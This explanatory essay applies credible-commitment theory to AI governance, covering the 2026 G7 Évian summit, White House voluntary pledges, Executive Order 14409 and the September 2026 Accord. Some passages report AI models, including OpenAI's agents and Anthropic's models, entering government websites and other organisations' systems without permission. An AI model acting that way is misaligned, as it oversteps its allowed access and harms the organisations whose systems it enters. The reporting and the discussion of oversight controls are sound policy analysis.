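# Whether heads of state need technology executives' cooperation to make credible AI governance commitments

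## The claim, and what makes a government's promise about AI believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep, even when doing so becomes a burden. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying why lenders trusted only some kings and why only some threats of war frightened an enemy. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because heads of state and heads of government (leaders, for short) now make promises to voters, allies and rivals about a technology that their governments mostly do not build.

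A small number of private companies, called frontier developers, train frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what the five most vocal large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) wanted from regulators.

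These companies hold the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Unless they publish the weights, they also decide who may use a model, in which countries and on what terms. They build the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that lead a model to refuse requests such as help with a cyberattack. They usually see test results first, so a developer may know about a dangerous ability for some time without any official knowing.

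### A strong claim and a weak one

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Among the commentary on the meeting, oracore.dev's *G7 should treat AI CEOs as power brokers, not guests* argued that governments need the executives "to make any credible commitment on safety or deployment". In its strong form, the claim is that no leader can make a believable promise about AI unless the executives freely agree to it, which would give a handful of executives a veto over public policy.

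The same commentary also makes the weaker claim that a state can draft principles but cannot on its own put cyber safeguards, access limits or safety tests into systems it does not build. This is much easier to accept. A city also needs builders to put in fire exits, but it can require them without the builders' agreement.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) shows how much the two claims can differ. It describes the executives as "sovereigns of intelligence" who control capabilities that governments depend on. Yet it urges the G7 to take the companies' proposal for common standards, rewrite it and enforce the result. That advice would make little sense if the executives held a veto.

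A company's refusal matters less when the government can turn to another supplier. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability, so a government that loses one supplier can probably switch to another. Cotra's larger worry is that governments may come to need AI to patch software, audit markets and defend territory against other people's AI, just as police need cars to chase criminals in cars. A refusal would do more harm to a government that dependent on AI, especially if one company had pulled well ahead of the rest.

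### How a promise becomes believable

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that negotiators can gain strength by giving up some of their own freedom, provided the other side sees them do it and nobody can easily undo it. For example, a buyer might want to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. Saying "not a dollar more" achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay anything above $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, so they would refuse it.

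Schelling also saw that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Such a commitment lasts only while the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to release the buyer.

To be believed, a promise needs some way of holding its maker to it. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could touch. A promise also has to concern something that others can observe. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base amounts, nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalized, and Schelling judged that the plan lacked plausibility for that reason. A leader's promise of "safe AI" has the same problem, whereas people could at least check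 a promise that no frontier model will go on sale before a public body has tested it.

Even a precise and sincere promise can fail, because the government has to keep it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it could say it will never pay for dams. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the army engineers then build levees.

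In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and the government sets policies π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. By the second period, x₁ has already been chosen, so a policymaker who picks the best π₂ at that point ignores how the expected π₂ influenced x₁. A plan made in advance would count that influence. The two approaches lead to the same π₂ only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if changes in x₁ make no difference to social welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even if the later policymaker thinks carefully about the whole future, because that policymaker still has no reason to honour what people expected in the past.

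Suppose a leader promises to pull from the market any AI model that fails a safety test. Hospitals and banks adopt a model early anyway, guessing that no government would switch it off once they rely on it. When the model fails its test, the government's least painful choice is to grant an exception, as they expected.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) used seventeenth-century England to study how a ruler can make promises believable. A ruler can earn trust by behaving well over time or by accepting rules that prevent bad behaviour. Good behaviour seldom lasted, they argued, because wars repeatedly threatened rulers' survival, and a ruler who may not survive the year cares little about borrowing in the next decade. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the year's interest but refused to return the principal and had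 the loan renewed, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628.

After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and statutes set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade. War with France explains why the government wanted the money, but not why lenders charged less. North and Weingast read the falling rate as a sign that lenders feared default less.

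One part of their story gives the strong claim some support. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan formed the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loan accounts. If the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, and the Crown would have struggled to draw on its current loan. A private company's position thus made a state's promise more believable. But the government had invited the subscribers to form the Bank, and the Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's explicit consent, so the Bank's check on the Crown operated within Parliament's.

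*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they back down, typically through the anger of a domestic audience. Or they can sink costs by spending resources up front, as when a state mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, though this raises the risk of war. In AI policy, leaders can tie their hands by making a precise pledge in public or writing it into statute, and can sink costs by funding a public testing institute with its own engineers and computers.

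The evidence since then is mixed. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs changed their judgments of a leader's resolve. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that both signals raised credibility when the costs were high, but that low-cost signals of either kind were no more persuasive than costless ones. This is discouraging for pledges that take a leader little time or effort.

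Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, objects more broadly that states avoid tying their hands at all, because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war. Reiter's cases are promises to fight, which are far riskier than a promise to test software. A promise to hold back AI development while a rival might be cheating comes much closer to that level of risk, so leaders can be expected to keep a way out of it.

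*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader bargaining at two tables at once, with foreign governments at one and domestic groups at the other. An agreement reached abroad needs "ratification" at home, which Putnam defines broadly as any domestic decision needed to endorse the agreement or carry it out, including but not limited to a parliamentary vote. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed. The strong claim is, in effect, that frontier developers can also make ratification fail by refusing to cooperate.

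Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader could keep a promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep it but cannot. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls by the end of 1980. His partners worried mainly about whether he could do it, since Congress had blocked his energy programme. In April 1979 Carter lawfully bypassed this apparent veto by choosing to lift the controls gradually through administrative action, and by October 1981 American prices had reached world levels.

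Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of defection apart, so a leader who has changed their mind about a commitment can falsely claim that technology companies are preventing the government from keeping it.

### Four promises a leader can make

When a government promises to regulate companies at home, it is promising its citizens and any foreign governments that expect to share the harm if something goes wrong. To keep the promise, officials have to make companies change their conduct. The government is tempted to let the matter drop when enforcement would drive away investment or lose a lead over a competitor abroad.

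A promise to give allies access to frontier models works differently, since developers generally want customers. Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for broader access to Mythos, an Anthropic model useful in cyber defence. The obstacle was the American government. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Washington had ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two frontier models, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. An ally therefore has to believe that the American president will not reverse course, which no technology executive can guarantee.

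A leader may also promise a rival restraint, for instance by agreeing not to train models beyond a certain scale if the other side does the same. Each government then has to control its own developers and, harder still, show the other that it has done so. Schelling gave the example of two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither can trust the other's word, they may have to make the island useless to both. There is no obvious way to do that to software, so such a promise depends heavily on verification, the means by which each side checks on the other.

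Finally, a leader can promise to limit the government's own use of AI, say by ruling out certain kinds of surveillance. The government must keep this promise, and it also has the strongest motive to break it. A company that remains free to refuse such work might make the promise more credible, somewhat as the Bank of England did, because officials who changed their minds would have to find another supplier. If Cotra is right about how close the leading developers are, they might find one quickly. The check would be much stronger if several developers refused together, or if a law protected their right to refuse.

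### What "cooperation" can mean

People who say that governments need the companies' cooperation may mean any of four things. Consent is a company's free agreement to do something it could lawfully refuse. Compliance is obedience to a law or order, whether or not the company agrees with it. Information includes test results, accident reports and explanations of how a model works. Engineering work is building safeguards, running tests or fixing flaws.

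These overlap, which causes much of the confusion. Consent and compliance are reasons a company acts. Information and engineering work are things it may provide for either reason. Anthropic was complying when it shut down its models in June, and its staff also had to do the work of turning them off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 leaders that the company "will be governed by the laws of the United States", as quoted in Axios' *New global order*. That is a promise to comply, and it does not make American law depend on OpenAI's approval.

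The weak claim concerns information and engineering work, and the strong claim concerns consent. The strong claim follows from the weak one only if governments cannot compel what they need. That seems doubtful for information, since tax authorities and bank supervisors compel disclosure every day. The case is stronger for engineering, because an inspector can confirm that a safeguard exists but will have trouble telling how hard the engineers tried to make it work. Schelling observed that employers pay salesmen a commission because they cannot measure effort directly. A regulator with the same problem has to set rules about results, such as how often attacks on a model succeed. Such rules can work where good tests exist, but where only the developer knows how to write the test, a regulator gains much more from willing help than from grudging obedience.

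### When a company will keep a rule

Orders do not carry themselves out, of course. A simple test of whether a company will keep a rule compares what it stands to lose by breaking the rule with what it stands to gain:

p × e × F + R ≥ G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, and e is the chance that the government then enforces the rule. F is the penalty, R is the loss of reputation and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Breaking the rule brings no net gain if the left side is at least as large as G.

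In a hypothetical case, a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a required test and reaching the market earlier. The penalty is $1.5 billion, with no loss of reputation. The chance of detection, p, is 0.8, but the government seldom punishes violations it detects, so e is 0.3. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 × $1.5 billion, or $360 million, which is too little to deter the developer even though the fine is three times the gain. If e rose to 0.6, the expected penalty would be $720 million, enough to deter the developer. The threshold is an e of about 0.42. A legislature that could not change e would have to raise the fine to nearly $2.1 billion to make the rule effective, and a larger fine may be harder to impose.

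The chance of detection often depends on the company. If e stays at 0.6 but p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because the developer discloses less, the expected penalty drops to $450 million, which is again too little. Sometimes even the company does not know what its systems have done. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator without the company noticing. Outside monitoring might have caught this, but mandatory reporting would not have.

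As in the flood plain example, the chance of enforcement, e, depends on the leader. A developer that expects ministers to back down will set e low, whatever the statute requires. Some arrangements include no public enforcement at all. Görgen describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The expected public penalty is therefore zero, which leaves only R in the formula. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the same document more favorably, as a path toward self-regulation, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the companies are setting up a national structure to govern themselves. Self-regulation would change the calculation only if the new structure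 could impose a loss that a developer would notice.

Other arrangements take e out of one leader's control. Independent courts do this, as they did for England's creditors. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. A country that fell short risked being blacklisted in the financial markets, and that penalty did not depend on what its own government wanted.

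The formula leaves out that executives may obey because they think a rule is right, and that G can rise sharply once a company suspects its competitors are cheating. It also describes only the company's side of the bargain, while a leader can break a promise that every company was ready to keep. So any promise about AI raises three questions. Who could carry it out: officials, one developer, or several developers at once? Could the company refuse, and what would it lose in fines, contracts or market access if it did? And what would make it hard for the leader to drop the promise next year, or for a successor to drop it?

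## The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026

The working lunch on AI took place on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains. An Anthropic executive attended, as did the president who five days earlier had cut foreign users off from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) finds that the G7 had held only one formal session with the private sector in its 52 years before Évian, when Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, hosted internet executives at Deauville in 2011. France hosted both meetings, which suggests that the guest list partly reflected the host's habits as well as the importance of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the invitations to a French strategy of placing market leaders alongside states, which France had already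 followed at its AI summit in February 2025.

### Who sat at the table

France invited 12 technology leaders, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Sam Altman came for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind. Two more came from large American companies: Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce. Each of the other G7 countries had a company there: Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Sarvam AI came from India, which was a guest at the summit.

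According to Axios, President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, while President Macron of France sat between Amodei and Benioff. Altman also held bilateral meetings, which leaders normally hold with each other, with many of the heads of state, who repeatedly said they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed for photographs with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would usually sit. Macron had also discussed with Amodei how Europe might regain access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

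### What they said

Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," adding that companies develop the technology while citizens of the free world make the rules. Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports the remark as part of a plea for governments to take control of AI governance. Altman also proposed an international forum to set standards for testing models and provide impartial analysis of their risks.

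An executive who asks for rules still has an interest in what the rules will be, and a forum for discussion is a fairly light form of control. Even so, Altman's speech counts against the strong claim that leaders need the executives' consent, because he was in effect telling them that they did not need OpenAI's permission.

Amodei urged the democracies not to "splinter" over the release of advanced AI and to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. According to people familiar with the talks cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

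Macron was more critical of Washington. He said after the lunch that it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, but that cutting off foreigners was a "strictly nationalist" response. Newsday (2026) reports that he also warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products might disappear at any moment.

The lunch itself was apparently gentler. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told Politico (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that the group had not addressed the suspension "head-on" and had instead discussed how supply chains depend on one another. Trump mentioned the ceasefire with Iran and an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT. The Next Web reported that the gathering was more of a conversation than a negotiation and ended without binding commitments.

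### What the leaders promised

*The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 182 commitments in the nine statements that G7 leaders adopted at Évian. Critical minerals, drug smuggling and cancer each had a separate statement, but AI was covered within the statements on children's safety and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's AI governance effort, which had produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023.

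The summit's most ambitious wording on AI comes from the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. The leaders observe that research measuring how AI affects children "benefits from" shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They promise to support such research and ask their ministers to review progress by the end of the year. Bitter describes a broader commitment, reporting that leaders unanimously agreed to share data, carry out the evaluations and adopt the standards.

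Keeping that promise requires information from the companies, because researchers can hardly study how chatbots affect teenagers without the companies' records. The companies' consent is necessary only where no law compels them to hand those records over.

The same call urges companies to give chatbots default safety settings for children, parental controls and age checks. Only the companies can do most of this engineering work. The promise depends on their consent as long as governments merely "call on" them to do it, but a parliament can require it by law. At the close of the summit, Macron (2026) pointed out in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* that several governments had already passed laws to protect children online.

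A single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They also ask the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to improve information sharing and identify good practices, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more. Governments can do all of this alone. The discussions would be better informed if developers explained what their models can do, but no company could stop ministers from holding them.

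Macron also went further than these texts by announcing a platform on which a number of democracies would agree common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise the work at a September meeting. Governments could create the platform and write the standards without any company's consent. But they would need access to a model, or reliable test results, to find out whether it met the standards, and they would need the developer's compliance to get a failing model fixed.

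Most of these promises would do badly on Schelling's test of whether outsiders can tell if a promise has been kept. For example, a finance minister would need only one conversation about AI to have "further discussed" it.

### What a compliance score measures

The G7 nonetheless has a good record by one measure. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members act on their summit promises. Kirton, writing for the group the day before the lunch, put compliance with earlier commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74 percent overall and 76 percent for the United States. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments that leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the average was 91 percent and the American score was 84 percent.

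The group normally gives a country +1 for keeping a commitment fully or almost fully, 0 for keeping it in part and −1 for failing to act or acting against it. It then averages these marks and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100, so the percentages are not the share of promises kept. A country that kept three of five promises and partly kept the other two would average 0.6 and score 80 percent. One that only partly kept every promise would score 50 percent.

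The marks also measure what governments did, such as passing a law, funding a programme or holding a meeting, and not whether a company changed a model as a result or anybody became safer. A high score is easier to earn on a vague commitment than on a precise one. The score does not measure how hard the Kananaskis commitments were to keep, so the 91 percent does not show that G7 governments could keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model against its developer's wishes.

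### The "trusted partners" scheme

On the summit's opening night, representatives of several countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. The scheme would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions on foreigners. This was the promise that mattered most to the allies that week, but it appeared in none of the nine statements. Rose, Rinke and Payne attribute the plan to three diplomatic sources in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Majalla describes it as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

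The phrase "trusted partners" had already appeared in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Just Security points out that the order never defines the term. The order says only that developers will "collaborate" with the government to select the partners, which on paper gave companies a say in the choice.

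After the summit, Macron said that wider access would progress within weeks, and it partly did. Washington lifted its controls on the two Anthropic models on 30 June. Anthropic and the administration continued Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. The company had planned to extend it to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, and the European Union was still asking for Mythos, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. In the meantime, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

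By then OpenAI had also agreed, under pressure from the administration, to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that the company objected to making such a process the long-term default. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

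The administration finished its framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. In September, American companies were eager to join the programme, but according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, nobody outside the administration knew exactly how it worked.

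That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American officials had tested them. Anthropic appears to have agreed, and it offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to organisations in the United States (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. As the last months of 2026 began, allies therefore had some access to American models, but no published rule entitled them to it.

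The scheme needs a company's consent in one respect, since a developer could decline to serve foreign customers. In practice the developers wanted to sell, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to reach more partners abroad, but Washington's decision held things up. Officials often made requests when they might have given orders, so a developer could in principle have refused. But Anthropic had seen in June what the government could do to a model that worried officials, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

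### Did the leaders depend on the companies or on Washington?

One reading of Évian is that the seating reflected the executives' real standing. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) describes them as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders, because their companies now control capabilities of a kind that states used to hold. This view has some merit. Kirton writes that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that the release of Mythos had shocked them all by exposing weaknesses in their countries' cybersecurity. Such leaders need people who can tell them what the next model will do and how to defend against it, and most of those people work for the developers.

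The seating is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Benioff sat beside Macron and no government depends on Salesforce for frontier models. A host can seat guests to flatter them, to attract investment or to get a good photograph. The Policy Center for the New South itself notes that the meeting created no formal institutional arrangements, so the executives gained no vote or other standing power over what the G7 does.

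The other reading, that the leaders' most urgent problem was an American decision, fits the events better. The allies took their request for access to the commerce secretary. Amodei sat across the table from Trump and still could not offer Macron Anthropic's models. Leaders told Altman that they wanted dependable partners, but OpenAI could not guarantee that it would be one, and within days it was limiting its new model under government pressure.

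The EU could use OpenAI's cyber model while it waited for Anthropic's, but switching suppliers would not have solved the problem, because the White House could approach both companies at once, as it did in September.

This reading can also be taken too far. By July, Washington had controlled access for only weeks, and a later president could loosen that control, which would let the developers choose their foreign customers again. At Évian the allies lacked the American government's permission, but they also depended on the developers for information and engineering, and American control did not reduce that dependence.

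Bitter takes the presence of domestic companies at the lunch as a sign that the other members regarded dependence on the United States as a liability. Macron said that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, and Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the gathering that the G7 should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. A strong Canadian or French model would give the allies a supplier that the US government could not cut off so easily, though the company that built it would have some bargaining power over its own government.

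## Voluntary pledges to the White House from 2023 to 2026

The American government had relied on AI companies' goodwill for three years before the Évian summit. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. These were public pledges that carried no legal penalty of their own if a company broke them. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

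### What the companies promised in 2023

In two of the pledges, the companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous flaws, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. In two more, on security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, including by employees, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. In the other four, on public trust, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society such as discrimination, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

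The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover GPT-4, which OpenAI was then selling. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the best one the signing company had made.

The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the compulsory part of Biden's policy, but nobody withdrew the voluntary pledges, so they remained in place at least on paper.

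### How far the companies kept their word

The White House had not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. Under the pledge on societal risks, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

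The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague pledges.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect what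 those companies would have done anyway.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned full marks. The paper reports the average for this pledge as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero on that pledge.

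One of the most worrying results for a government concerns the pledge to share information. All 16 companies belonged to at least one forum for exchanging it, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models.

These scores measure public disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what companies actually do. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it, since a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the pledge on public reporting committed the companies to publishing evidence. Meta, by contrast, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of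 some abuse. Many companies also got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

The study shows that outsiders could not verify about half of the companies' promises, but not that the companies broke them. For a leader who wants to be believed, an unverifiable promise is nearly as bad as a broken one. In 2025, voters and allied governments had no good way to find out whether most of the signatories protected their model weights. The only model reporting indicator that every company met was publishing what its models can do, which a company with a product to sell would probably do without being asked.

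Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each signatory's business, and come with evidence the public can check. The Trump administration had a chance to follow this advice in 2026.

### The order Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026, officials drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, developers would voluntarily share powerful models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing security weaknesses. Trump was to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present.

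Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump spoke with David Sacks, his AI adviser, and with chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

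Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a different version, Executive Order 14409. It cut the maximum early-access period from 90 days to 30 and expressly excluded mandatory licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a model. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order alongside Trump's removal of what it called Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

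The shorter period gives government testers at most a third of the time the draft would have, and a developer may lawfully offer less time or none. In September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the resulting framework, which was still unpublished (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A president who says officials are reviewing dangerous models can hardly expect much credit for it while the rules of the review are secret.

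### Whether the executives vetoed it

People understandably read the events of May as a veto. Two of the world's richest technology executives called the president, he dropped the order, and when he eventually signed a version of it, he asked less of their companies. "It could be CEOs, or egos in general," one government official told Axios when trying to explain why the order was dropped.

But Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks "hated" the order too. Sacks worked for the president, so his objection came from inside the government. Axios reports that the calls took place but not what Zuckerberg or Musk said, so it is hard to know whether they changed Trump's mind or agreed with a decision he was already inclined to make.

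The industry was also divided. Technology companies broadly supported testing models, and the leading developers were already letting a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test theirs. One industry source had narrower worries about the draft, asking why the Treasury should lead on a subject that other agencies knew better, and whether 90 days with the American government would stop a company from giving its model to allied countries for their own safety tests. (That second worry proved a good one, since by September the White House was asking for just such a delay before Britain could test new models.)

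Zuckerberg and Musk seem to have had influence over Trump in May, possibly a lot of it, but they did not have a veto, which would have stopped him even if he wanted to act. No law or technical obstacle would have prevented him from signing the May draft over their objections. Ten days after he signed the weaker order, his administration ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, so he was evidently willing to act against a developer's wishes when he saw a reason to.

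Executives had much less influence when they wanted more regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings in September met political resistance in Washington. Executives could still have had a veto, since a veto is only a power to block, but this resistance suggests that a shortage of willing executives was not what held up federal rules that month.

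### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement with six companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the agreement's title is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House also released the text under a plainer title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

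*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sam Altman was giving the keynote at an OpenAI conference that day. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges.

The Accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

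- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
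- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

Earlier incidents clearly prompted the line about break-ins. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. The second and fourth layers could help with this problem because they would let a worried employee warn the board without going through the executives who had ignored the warning.

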